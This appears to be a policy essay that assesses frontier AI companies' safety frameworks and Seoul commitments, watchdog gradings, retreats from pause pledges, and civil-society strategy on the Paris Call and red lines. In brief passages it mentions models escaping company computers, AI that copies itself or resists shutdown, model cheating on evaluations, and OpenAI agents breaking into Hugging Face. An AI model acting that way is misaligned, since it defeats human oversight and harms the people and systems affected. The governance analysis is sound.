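Mistral's failure to publish a safety framework is more serious than Inflection's. Inflection had lost its chief executive and most of its staff to Microsoft two months before the Seoul summit and had turned to selling AI to businesses, whereas Mistral still develops large general-purpose models. Mistral has signed the EU's Code of Practice, whose signatories must give the European AI Office a safety framework, so the Office may have one that the public hasn't seen. That would satisfy the Code, but not the promise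 Mistral made at Seoul to publish its framework.

### What the frameworks contain

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 published frameworks on nine elements but does not grade them. METR proposed policies of this kind in 2023, so it is describing an idea it helped to create. It warns that listing a policy is not an endorsement.

| Element | Frameworks that have it (of 12) | Missing from |
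|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | None |
| Arrangements for accountability | 12 | None |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | None |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
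| Tests that try to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

Every company has a process for changing its policy, but a third have no conditions for halting development. The Seoul commitments included setting thresholds and making a promise that covered both developing and deploying a model. Only the frameworks of Anthropic, G42 (a company in Abu Dhabi), Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI contain thresholds and conditions for halting both development and deployment. By that reading, six of the 20 signatories had delivered the core of what they promised by December 2025.

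Cohere has the fewest elements, with four. Its framework mostly covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. These are sensible concerns for a company that mainly sells to businesses, but they only loosely fit a promise about severe risks from the most advanced models. The framework explicitly leaves out the risk of models acting autonomously because Cohere considers research on that risk still immature.

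METR's table also can't show how weak an element is. It lists xAI as having capability thresholds, but xAI wrote only that it "may utilize" the thresholds in its framework.

### How good are they?

SaferAI goes further and grades the quality of the commitments. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the same 12 documents on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Within each group, the criteria have fixed weights.

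A company gets 0% on a criterion if it never mentions the subject, 10% for a bare reference, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than discretionary wording such as "we may consider". One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it will accept in each area, such as a number of deaths from biological weapons or an amount of economic damage from cyberattacks. A description in words is enough, but every company scored below 25% on setting such limits. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached, although the Seoul text calls for checkable thresholds.

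Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Anthropic's total is the average of 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing them, 41% for treating them and 49% for governance, so its lead comes largely from having settled who is responsible for what. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 51%, nearly three times the median, if it copied the best provision any competitor had written on each criterion.

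These percentages measure how close companies come to an ideal that the researchers admit is demanding for a young industry, so Anthropic's 34% doesn't mean that it delivered a third of what it promised at Seoul. SaferAI also disclosed a conflict of interest: it helped G42, which came third with 24%, write its framework. Readers can check for favouritism because SaferAI published its reasoning for all 780 scores.

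The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for much tighter control of advanced AI, grades companies more broadly. Safety frameworks are only one of the six domains in its 37-indicator index. The others are risk assessment, current harms, existential safety (preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing. Seven outside reviewers receive public documents, test results, press reports, and survey answers from the five of nine companies that responded. Each reviewer grades some of the domains from A+ to F and decides how much each indicator matters. Institute staff average the reviewers' grades for each domain, then average the six domain grades.

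| | METR | Stelling and colleagues (SaferAI) | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edition | December 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Subject | 12 published frameworks | The same 12 frameworks | Nine companies' policies and conduct |
| Items | 9 elements | 65 criteria in 4 groups | 37 indicators in 6 domains |
| Weights | None | Fixed within groups, groups equal | Each reviewer decides within domains, domains equal |
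| Evidence | The frameworks | The frameworks | Public documents, benchmarks, press reports, company survey |
| Top | Six companies with all nine elements | Anthropic, 34% | Anthropic, C+ (2.66, where A+ is 4.3) |
| Bottom | Cohere, four elements | Cohere, 8% | Mistral, F (0.33) |

Letting reviewers choose the weights uses their expertise well but makes the grades hard to check. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers broadly agreed or one harsh reviewer lowered a company's grade. The reviewers had relevant expertise and, the institute says, no conflicts of interest. One of them is Sneha Revanur, the president of Encode, an organisation that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025. OpenAI still came second, with a C, but it could easily have objected to her role if it had done worse.

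Some of the indicators also reward agreement with the institute. Companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement it organised, which opposes developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. These are two of 37 indicators, so they can't explain much of the gap between a C+ and an F. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that several prominent reviewers share the institute's fears about advanced AI.

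Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights, because their customers decide how to adapt and protect the models. This objection is reasonable for the indicator on whether a developer stops users from removing safeguards through further training. It does not justify the lack of a safety framework, which an open-weight developer can write as easily as any other developer.

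The institute took the indicators for its safety frameworks domain from SaferAI and used evidence that SaferAI supplied, though the institute's own reviewers did the grading. The two sets of marks are therefore not independent, so Anthropic and OpenAI's position at the top of both tables should not count as two separate findings.

### Meta in each assessment

Meta shows how differently the instruments can treat one company.

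| Assessment | Question | Meta's result |
|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project, February 2025 | Did it fulfil every part of the Seoul promise? | No |
| METR, December 2025 | Which of nine elements does its framework contain? | All nine |
| Stelling and colleagues, December 2025 | How complete and firm is the framework? | 21%, fourth of 12 |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026, frameworks only | How good is the framework? | C−, fourth of nine |
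| Future of Life Institute, July 2026, overall | How responsibly does the company behave? | D+, fourth of nine |

Meta gets full marks in METR's table because it wrote at least something on every element. On halting, for example, it said it would stop development if a model reached Meta's critical threshold and the risk could not be mitigated. SaferAI also scored detail. It rated Meta highest of the 12 companies for risk modelling, at 41%, because Meta had published scenarios such as a small group of low-skilled people managing complex laboratory work with a model's help. But Meta scored only 15% on governance, where SaferAI looks for named decision-makers, auditors and board oversight.

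METR's nine elements do not include the dangers a framework covers, which METR lists separately. The version of Meta's framework that METR examined covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not loss of control. By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was crediting Meta with provisions on loss of control, so its reviewers were reading a newer, fuller version.

Meta's overall grade is lower than its framework grade because the institute also looks at conduct. The reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper but undermined by the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement, and they gave Meta an F for existential safety. Conduct also explains why the institute puts Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta, while SaferAI scores Meta a point higher. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of safety research, which SaferAI doesn't count, and hedges its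 framework with phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", which SaferAI marks down.

METR's table is the best guide to whether Meta kept its Seoul commitments, because its elements are closest to the Seoul text. A D+ for general conduct is a poor grade, but it isn't evidence that Meta broke those commitments.

### Promises that changed after signing

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic acted on the policy in May 2025, when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached its threshold for weapons of mass destruction. It did not need to pause because the safeguards were ready, and it released the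 model with stricter security and stronger protection against misuse.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 without that commitment. Semafor's "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. GovAI summarised Anthropic's main justification as a collective action problem, in which catastrophic risk depends on what every frontier developer does and a company that slows down alone falls behind.

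This argument is serious when applied to some risks. If three other companies sell a model that can help with a cyberattack, the world gains little when a fourth refuses to sell one. The argument is much weaker for dangers that come from inside the company. If a model breaks out of Anthropic's computers, or thieves steal the model's weights because security was poor, the harm is real whatever competitors are doing. Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, so it could have foreseen the problem when it made the promise.

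METR, where the idea of such policies began, criticised the change. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) quotes METR's policy director, who called the revision "more evidence that society is not prepared" for potential catastrophic risks from AI. He feared that abandoning "binary thresholds" could allow a "frog-boiling effect". A binary threshold forces a decision when a model crosses it. Without one, each model can be slightly more dangerous than the last, with no single release seeming like the moment to stop.

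Anthropic has at least been open about its revisions. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists every version since 2023, including four more between April and July 2026. The company now also publishes a safety roadmap with goals, where it records when it changes its mind. In one entry, it says it had become sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two, though it still planned to finish the first phase of that work. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments appeared to have weakened over time without clear justification. They argued that unless companies record their changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily distinguish a sensible adjustment from a retreat. Even when a company is open, watchdogs have to keep up with its changes, which in Anthropic's case means comparing five versions of one policy in under five months.

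The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as Anthropic, had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. One reviewer described this as a "moving goalpost". Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In METR's comparison, these four companies were among the six whose frameworks had thresholds and both halting conditions. The Future of Life Institute's index doesn't cover the other two, G42 and Microsoft.

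xAI's retreat looks worse. Its draft framework of early 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, whose results on cyberattack tests exceeded them, and in August it published a final framework without them. It also released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, despite having committed itself to sharing such results. Yet in November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed xAI's framework as "substantially implemented", the same description it gave Anthropic's, because that was how xAI had answered the survey. A company's account of its own compliance is weak evidence, and the index is better when its reviewers can set it against something else.

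In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, provided that several leading companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time, under terms everyone could verify. This may well be a better plan than stopping alone, but each company made its Seoul promise individually, and the text has no exception for what competitors do.

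### The Chinese signatories

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at Seoul. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that the people who drafted the commitments had approached other Chinese companies beforehand, and that those companies' absence did not necessarily show a lack of interest. 01.AI and MiniMax joined later, bringing the number of Chinese signatories to three.

None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework by the end of 2025, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* also concluded that none had complied. Zhang and colleagues, who count IBM and Samsung as having failed too, put the total at eight of 20 signatories, which means that five of the 17 other companies also missed the promise. Three companies are too few to say much about Chinese developers in general.

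Chinese developers can point to domestic rules and promises. The government requires providers of public generative AI services to register their models and pass a security assessment before release, though the assessments mostly concern content, discrimination and individual rights. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed separate Chinese safety commitments, promising to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. The industry updated these commitments in July 2025, and five more companies joined, but DeepSeek did not take part in the update.

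Disclosure is rare. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, which found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking without publishing the results. Developers have had an example to copy since July 2025, when Concordia and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a full risk management framework. It sets "yellow lines" that call for stronger protection and "red lines" that can halt a model's development or release. Adapting it would take Zhipu far less work than writing its own.

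The Future of Life Institute gave Z.ai and Alibaba a D− for safety frameworks, although neither has published one, and told both that the grade largely reflected Chinese regulation. Mistral, which also has no published framework but operates under the EU's AI Act, got an F. The institute added its guide to Chinese rules to make the comparison fairer, and reviewers may have had other reasons for the difference. But a company that promised to write a safety framework shouldn't get credit in that category because its government has rules.

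### Does a promise with an escape clause count as kept?

The Seoul text also has an escape clause. The companies wrote that their "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" to meeting the agreed outcomes "may evolve", provided they publish the changes and their reasons. Those paragraphs include the promise, in paragraph IV, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they can't control. Read literally, the text therefore lets a company drop that promise if it publicly explains why. Anthropic could defend its February revision this way.

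The other reading is that a company may change how it measures and reduces risk but must still stop when its methods fail. This fits the stated reason for the clause, which is that the science is still developing. Better science could justify a new test or a different threshold, but a company that cites competition is using the clause for something else. This reading is more convincing, although the drafters could have settled the matter by exempting paragraph IV from the clause.

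Most escape clauses are in the frameworks themselves. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to decisions as important as pausing development, often with no indication of who makes the final decision. A promise with exceptions still commits a company to something if outsiders can check whether the exceptions apply, but a promise to act when the company considers it appropriate commits it to nothing. OpenAI's clause about competitors falls between these two cases. Anyone can see whether a competitor has released a powerful model, but OpenAI judges whether that model is high-risk and whether its safeguards are comparable.

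So a company can have kept its promise to publish a framework while leaving its promise not to deploy dangerous models practically untestable. The 12 companies that published frameworks deserve credit for doing so, since eight others did not. But an outsider can fairly say that a company kept its promise not to deploy only if its framework specified, before the model existed, what would count as too dangerous and what would excuse the company from stopping.

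These clauses now have legal consequences because California can fine large developers under SB 53 for violating their own frameworks, though what counts as a violation is still unclear. A vaguer framework is harder to violate. The law partly addresses this by requiring developers that materially change their frameworks to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't require the justification to be good.

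## Should a research organisation endorse a weak commitment or hold out for a binding one?

Civil-society organisations could sign the Paris Call, so bodies that would normally judge such a text had to decide whether to sign it. LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri did. CeSIA criticised the Call and seems not to have signed. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), a Turkish broadcaster's report on the Canadian government's list of signatories, includes the other four but not CeSIA. This doesn't prove that CeSIA refused, because the list is still open and doesn't show whether anybody asked it to sign.

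### What the five organisations want

The list doesn't explain why the organisations signed, but most of them have taken positions elsewhere. Three of the four signatories have ties to the campaign for binding red lines that CeSIA helped to launch. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* includes Siméon Campos and Henry Papadatos, who run SaferAI, and Yoshua Bengio of LawZero also signed the call. AI Safety Connect, which organises meetings between governments and AI specialists, gave the campaign a platform at the United Nations in 2025 and again in New Delhi.

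Ifri is the exception because it is a foreign-policy institute with broader interests. *Artificial Promises or Real Regulation?* (De Roucy-Rochegonde, 2025), written for Ifri by the director of its technology centre, examines global AI governance. The institute has favoured an adaptable framework, and the Paris Call suits that preference fairly well.

After the New Delhi summit, CeSIA described voluntary principles as "all but designed to be sidestepped or ignored". So CeSIA, SaferAI and Bengio apparently agree that governments should eventually ban some things outright, but they differ on whether signing a text without bans helps to achieve that.

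### The case for signing

President Macron made the usual argument for starting with a weak text when he said that France and its partners were creating "the beginning" of frontier AI regulation, Journal du Net reported. The Élysée also wants the separate charter on children to inform national and European legislation.

The Bletchley Declaration led to cooperation between Britain and Canada, but this cooperation gives developers no new duties. In 2024 the two countries agreed that their AI safety institutes would work together, which the Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* presented as building on Bletchley. They renewed the partnership in October 2026. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*, they added work on common security standards and regular exchanges about frontier capabilities, and will explore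 staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The Seoul commitments led to more, because California made publishing a safety framework a legal duty.

The February 2025 Paris statement led to less. Unlike the Seoul text, it gave legislators nothing specific to copy. Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, thought governments should have used the summit to make the Bletchley and Seoul promises binding, requiring companies to run safety tests before release and share the results. They didn't, and Olson, in *Paris AI summit’s pinky promises aren’t enough to keep us safe*, judged that the agreement did almost nothing for safety.

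None of these outcomes depended on a research organisation's signature. Senator Wiener could copy the Seoul promise into a Californian bill without any watchdog having endorsed it. Wang and colleagues and the Midas Project also scored companies against promises that neither group had signed.

Signing might also protect an organisation's access to officials, but CeSIA's experience suggests that criticism harms access less than people fear. CeSIA mocked the New Delhi Declaration in February 2026, and by May it was running a consultation with the Paris Peace Forum to prepare material for G7 ministries. However, French officials had little reason to resent an attack on an Indian text. CeSIA has now criticised a declaration that its own president launched, which is a harder test of whether criticism harms access.

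A better reason to sign this particular text is that the version the Élysée published commits "policy makers, researchers and developers" alike to establishing the common framework for evaluating frontier models. A civil-society signatory can therefore ask to help draft the framework, as one of the parties that promised to establish it. SaferAI, which already has 65 criteria for judging company frameworks, could contribute a great deal. The governments may still leave it out, but they would then have to explain why they had excluded a signatory.

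### The case for refusing

When a safety organisation signs a commitment, it lends credibility to the other signatories. A company under criticism can point out that it signed the same text as Bengio's non-profit, and most people who hear this will not check what the text requires.

This matters most for SaferAI, which has scored the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI, all now its co-signatories. If SaferAI raises Cohere's 8% score next year, some readers will wonder whether Cohere improved or SaferAI became more lenient. SaferAI publishes its reasoning for each score, which helps, but it would have been simpler to avoid the doubt by not signing.

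LawZero has a different difficulty, which is that it can't easily present itself as a disinterested judge of Canada's commitments. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in September that his government was investing $150 million in Bengio's efforts to build safer AI. Canada then signed the Call. Bengio had supported international rules long before, so there is no reason to think the money bought a signature.

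The other worry is that a weak text reduces the pressure for law, because ministers can point to it when someone asks what they are doing. Florian Martin-Bariteau, the Ottawa law professor who wanted regulators to follow up the Call, told Global News that he did not object to anything in it. His government had just made a voluntary agreement with AI companies about the noise and pollution from data centres, so he had some reason to suspect that it was making a habit of such agreements.

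It is hard to show that voluntary texts delay laws. Congress has not turned the 2023 White House commitments into law, but it might well have passed no law without them either. California legislated a little over a year after the Seoul summit, so a voluntary text doesn't always remove the urgency to legislate.

Refusing doesn't reliably produce a better text either. Britain declined to sign the 2025 Paris statement. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* quoted a government spokesperson as saying that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. The declaration from the next summit, in New Delhi, was no firmer. Britain lost little by refusing, since it signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity the same day, and a RUSI commentary described the refusal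 as a possible defence of what the Bletchley summit had started.

The United States refused to sign the same statement while its vice-president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. Europe 1's *Sommet de Paris* reported the two absences together, as a sign of division. The list of signatories alone did not show that one government was criticising vagueness and the other was worried about too much regulation. A refusal needs a published explanation, ideally on the same day. CeSIA did this with the Paris Call, and Stanciuc put CeSIA's verdict in the headline while giving LawZero's support a single sentence.

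### Signing with conditions

Human-rights groups faced this choice in 2008, when Google, Microsoft and Yahoo agreed on principles for handling government demands to censor users or hand over their data. The companies and several non-profits formed the Global Network Initiative (GNI) to oversee the principles. Reporters Without Borders had taken part in the negotiations but declined to endorse the result and published its reasons, including loopholes in the wording. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, joined and helped run the GNI. It resigned in 2013 because secrecy rules on American surveillance prevented the companies from speaking openly even to their partners in the GNI.

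Both choices were defensible. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had five years of influence inside the scheme, and its resignation made news because it had been a member. An organisation that signs the Paris Call could prepare for a possible withdrawal by publishing a short reservation with a deadline. SaferAI, for example, could announce that it will withdraw its name if the promised public repository is not online by November 2027.

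Without such a date, an endorsement tends to outlast the commitment, as with Anthropic's retreat from its pause promise in February 2026. CeSIA's *Le Bon, la Brute et le Truand* observed that most people missed the retreat because they were watching the company's dispute with the Pentagon. An organisation that had praised the original promise needed to notice.

Organisations that mainly convene or advise can reasonably sign a text like the Paris Call if they publish their conditions for signing. Those that grade the signatories should usually not sign, since they can use the text just as well without signing and need people to trust their grading.

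### The red lines campaign

The Global Call for AI Red Lines is the best-known alternative to signing whatever governments offer. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate, announced it in September 2025 at a high-level meeting for the United Nations' 80th anniversary. According to the campaign's press release (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025), "only an international agreement" can ensure that companies develop and deploy AI safely, and the campaign wants one by the end of 2026. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of CeSIA argued that nations which can't agree on what to do with AI "must at least agree on what AI must never do" (quoted in HOLO, *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity*, 2025).

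More than 200 people supported the campaign at its launch, including the Nobel physics laureates Geoffrey Hinton and John Hopfield, the former Peruvian president Francisco Sagasti and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the international body that inspects chemical weapons. The organisers offered possible red lines only as illustrations, such as a ban on AI systems that copy themselves without human authorisation or that nobody can shut down. This made it easier to attract a broad group of signatories but postponed the hardest part of the negotiation.

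It also meant that signing required little commitment. Jie Tang signed as the founder of Z.ai, a developer that promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework and, at the last count, had not done so. His signature may be sincere, and he may not control what the company publishes. But a call for a treaty places no obligation on a developer until there is a treaty, so in that respect it resembles the voluntary texts that CeSIA criticises.

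The campaign has since gained support mainly among people who were already worried. In February 2026, 145 professors in Germany demanded binding safety rules and an international agreement with red lines. Segerie (2026) says he has written about red lines with Stuart Russell for the OECD's policy website.

Governments have moved less. The Paris Call contains no red lines, and with weeks to go, the end-of-2026 deadline looked certain to pass without an agreement. The deadline was probably too early, since the chemical weapons treaty took more than a decade to negotiate. But it gave journalists and diplomats a date on which to ask what had happened, and the organisers would lose that advantage if they let it pass quietly. They could publish which governments support which red lines and set a new deadline for agreeing on the first one or two.

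### The call for a moratorium

Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* reported that in September 2026 a coalition went beyond asking for red lines and demanded a worldwide halt to frontier AI. The "60+" includes individual experts, so it doesn't show how many organisations took part.

A moratorium is easier to explain than a risk threshold. It also avoids arguing over which tests to trust, because everything above a certain level stops. But somebody still has to set that level, find out who is exceeding it, and decide what would end the halt. If governments stop only the training of new models, companies can keep improving existing ones with better tools and more computing time.

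The precedent is discouraging. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no leading developer paused, and one signatory, Elon Musk, founded xAI the same year. That letter relied on companies to stop voluntarily. The 2026 call is for a global halt, which would need governments, and it comes after Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a coordinated pause.

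Even a demand that fails can help more moderate organisations. The sociologist Herbert Haines found that moderate American civil-rights groups received more outside funding between 1957 and 1970 as radical groups became prominent. Similarly, officials who find a moratorium alarming may be more willing to discuss audits with SaferAI. But the demand can also hurt moderate organisations if opponents treat everyone who worries about AI as an advocate of shutting it down.

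### An inspection agency

Red lines and moratoriums both need somebody to check compliance. António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, supported an "IAEA for AI" in 2023, and Sam Altman said in February 2026 that the world might need something like it. CeSIA wants such an agency to verify red lines. It accepts that nuclear sites and data centres differ, but thinks inspectors could adapt some of the same tools.

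The most plausible version starts with hardware. Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips and enough electricity for a town, which is hard to hide. Inspectors could count the chips at a site, compare them with sales records, and check the site's logs against what its owner had declared. They would find it much harder to establish what the chips were doing without seeing the company's code. Finished models are even harder to monitor, because thieves can copy the weights onto ordinary storage.

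The nuclear precedent has two weaknesses. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in 1953 and the IAEA opened in 1957, but the treaty that obliges most countries to accept full inspections came into force only in 1970. That treaty also exempts the five recognised nuclear powers from this obligation. An AI agency on the same pattern could inspect Canada and Norway, but it would need permission to inspect the United States and China, where most frontier developers are.

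The chemical weapons treaty may be a better model. It imposes the same ban on every member, including the great powers, and its inspectors visit private chemical plants, which resemble AI companies more than state reactors do. It has failed at times, most obviously in Syria, which joined in 2013 and kept using chemical weapons.

Some governments have come close to the idea. In September 2026 leaders of about 20 countries, including Canada, Finland, Norway and Germany, signed a statement at the United Nations that called on member states to explore creating an institution that could "set standards, enable verification" and convene governments when models crossed capability thresholds, Karadeglija reported. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted that France had not signed. Seven weeks later the Paris Call listed the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", apparently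 the same statement, among the efforts it was building on, but didn't include the institution.

Canada, Finland and Norway signed both texts. A government can evidently sign a weak declaration and still support a stronger institution, and research organisations can probably do the same. But the stronger proposal disappeared from the later text, and nobody had to defend removing it. Organisations that want an agency could ask the three governments why they accepted its removal.

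### Four open letters

Research organisations would have more influence over such texts if they agreed beforehand on what they would accept. Jason Pielemeier, who directs the GNI, compared four recent open letters and found a good deal of agreement but little coordination. Pielemeier (2026), in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, covers these letters:

| Letter | Published | Organisers | Signatories |
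|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | July 2026 | Employees of frontier AI companies, with help from two non-profits, including Encode | 1,386 employees |
| *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* | September 2026 | AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluators | More than 200 academics, civil-society representatives and evaluators |
| *Trust Needs Evidence* | October 2026 | Researchers at two American think tanks, Brookings and the Council on Foreign Relations | 141, including company and government staff |
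| *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance* | October 2026 | MAP-AI, a project that the GNI runs with the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi | 84, mostly from outside Europe and North America |

All four groups want independent oversight, and all were responding at least partly to the speed of AI development. The employees asked the American government to help gain time to develop security measures and strengthen oversight. The human-rights group blamed competition between companies and between states for worsening inequality and outpacing regulators. Signatories of the other two letters focused on evaluation, partly in response to companies' own requests for outside scrutiny. Every group except the employees called for shared standards or jointly developed methods.

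Pielemeier sees the small overlap between signatories as a sign of poor coordination, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. Only employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so hardly anyone else could appear on both lists. He is also comparing his own project's letter with three others and recommending more of the collaboration that the project exists to provide. But he is right that four groups wrote separately, within four months, about much the same problem. An official who receives all four letters can respond to only the least demanding one and claim to have listened.

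Broader coalitions are possible. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026, about keeping people in charge of AI, has the support of about 40 organisations, including American trade unions, Christian groups, the Future of Life Institute and Pause AI. It would be even more useful if evaluators and rights groups agreed on two or three conditions for endorsing any future declaration, starting with a deadline and a public list of refused evaluations. If the four signatories and CeSIA had done this before the Élysée meeting, the French hosts might have had to choose between a firmer text and one that no safety organisation had signed.

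### Objections to binding rules

The American government objects on both economic and sovereignty grounds. Vance made the economic objection in 2025, and President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that his country rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. The economic objection deserves an answer, because strict rules in one country can send developers elsewhere. But a law can also cover foreign companies that sell in the country. The EU's AI Act applies to American companies that sell in Europe, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have stayed in that market.

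Other governments prefer to cooperate on methods and leave the rules to each country, as Japan's prime minister suggested after the Paris meeting. British prime minister Andy Burnham has asked the AI Security Institute to write new international standards with industry, according to the Egyptian news outlet Sada El-Balad's report *كارني يرحب بمبادرة رئيس الوزراء البريطاني لتعزيز التعاون الدولي بشأن الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Some European officials told CSIS after the 2025 summit that they would rather end the summits and work through existing United Nations bodies.

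Researchers who want standards first have a stronger argument, which is that evaluators still can't measure what a treaty would need to limit. METR's time-horizon estimates for one model ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated cheating. A treaty based on any of those figures could ban a harmless model or allow a dangerous one, and treaties are much harder to correct than technical standards. Binding rules aren't permanent either, as the delay to the AI Act's high-risk duties showed.

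That delay is also the best evidence against waiting for standards, since companies got more time partly because the technical standards were late. *Minimum Conditions* avoids this problem by asking governments to standardise, codify and enforce the conditions for credible evaluation, so that each new standard has legal force.

Regulation of steam boilers in the United States followed a similar course. In 1905 a boiler exploded in a Massachusetts shoe factory and killed 58 people. The state passed binding rules two years later, while engineers still disagreed about how to build a safe boiler. Other states wrote different rules. Manufacturers disliked having to meet several sets of rules, and the engineers' national code followed in 1914.

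## Does this scrutiny change what governments and companies do?

Scrutiny has probably had some effect on AI companies, mostly on whether and when they publish documents. The evidence that it has changed governments' joint texts is much thinner. Research organisations had spent years asking for much of what the Paris Call contains, but the Call also came four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so it is unclear how much their work influenced it.

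### Why influence is hard to prove

Civil-society organisations and companies sometimes ask for the same thing, which makes it hard to tell whose request had an effect. In November 2024 the Future of Life Institute asked for worldwide AI safety standards. In June 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman told the G7 leaders at Évian that the world needed "globally accepted standards for testing", according to an Associated Press report published by KSAT, *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). When governments and companies promised a common evaluation framework in November, the institute and OpenAI could both have claimed credit.

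The requests aren't independent of each other either. The Future of Life Institute's *Recommandations provisoires de FLI pour le Sommet pour l'Action sur l'IA* (2024) urged the French hosts to persuade large companies to accept outside evaluation, in line with the findings of the expert consultation led by the Future Society, so an official who heard this from both organisations had heard the same argument from each.

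Organisations also report their own successes, and few tell their donors about their failures. The institute says in the same document that the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI largely because of its own work and that of other civil-society groups. The claim has some support. Member states were already drafting rules for general-purpose systems in the first half of 2022, so the release of ChatGPT that November can't fully explain why the law covers them. But hundreds of organisations lobbied on the law, and the institute made the claim in a letter offering its expertise to a president.

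Private advice is harder still to trace. The institute says it gave the organisers of earlier summits essential information about advances in AI. That may be true, but an official who learns something by phone has no reason to record where it came from. Senior European Commission officials must publish their meetings with lobbyists, which helps a little, but each entry gives only a brief description of the subject, not what anyone said.

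### Four usable tests

An organisation's claim to have influenced a text is stronger if it can show that it made its request before the text appeared. The Future of Life Institute can do this for the February 2025 summit, because it published its requests on 26 November 2024, about 11 weeks earlier. Even so, the government may already have had the same plan.

Distinctive shared wording is better evidence of influence, provided it is clear who borrowed from whom. The institute arranged its requests under "science, solutions, standards", and the signatories of the 2025 statement named the same three principles in the text on the Prime Minister of Canada's website. But the institute explained that it took the three headings from President Macron, so the match does not show that the institute influenced the statement.

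The Paris Call contains an even odder word, "abliteration", which hobbyists working with open models popularised in 2024. Somebody close to that community must have suggested it, but not necessarily a research organisation, since Hugging Face and Mistral AI both signed the Call.

Officials sometimes cite the work that influenced them. The Paris Call, as published on Government.nl, lists five things it builds on: the G7's Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments, the Évian meeting, a Security Council meeting and the September call for control of frontier models. Governments organised or led all five. This is only weak evidence against civil-society influence, since diplomats mostly cite other diplomats.

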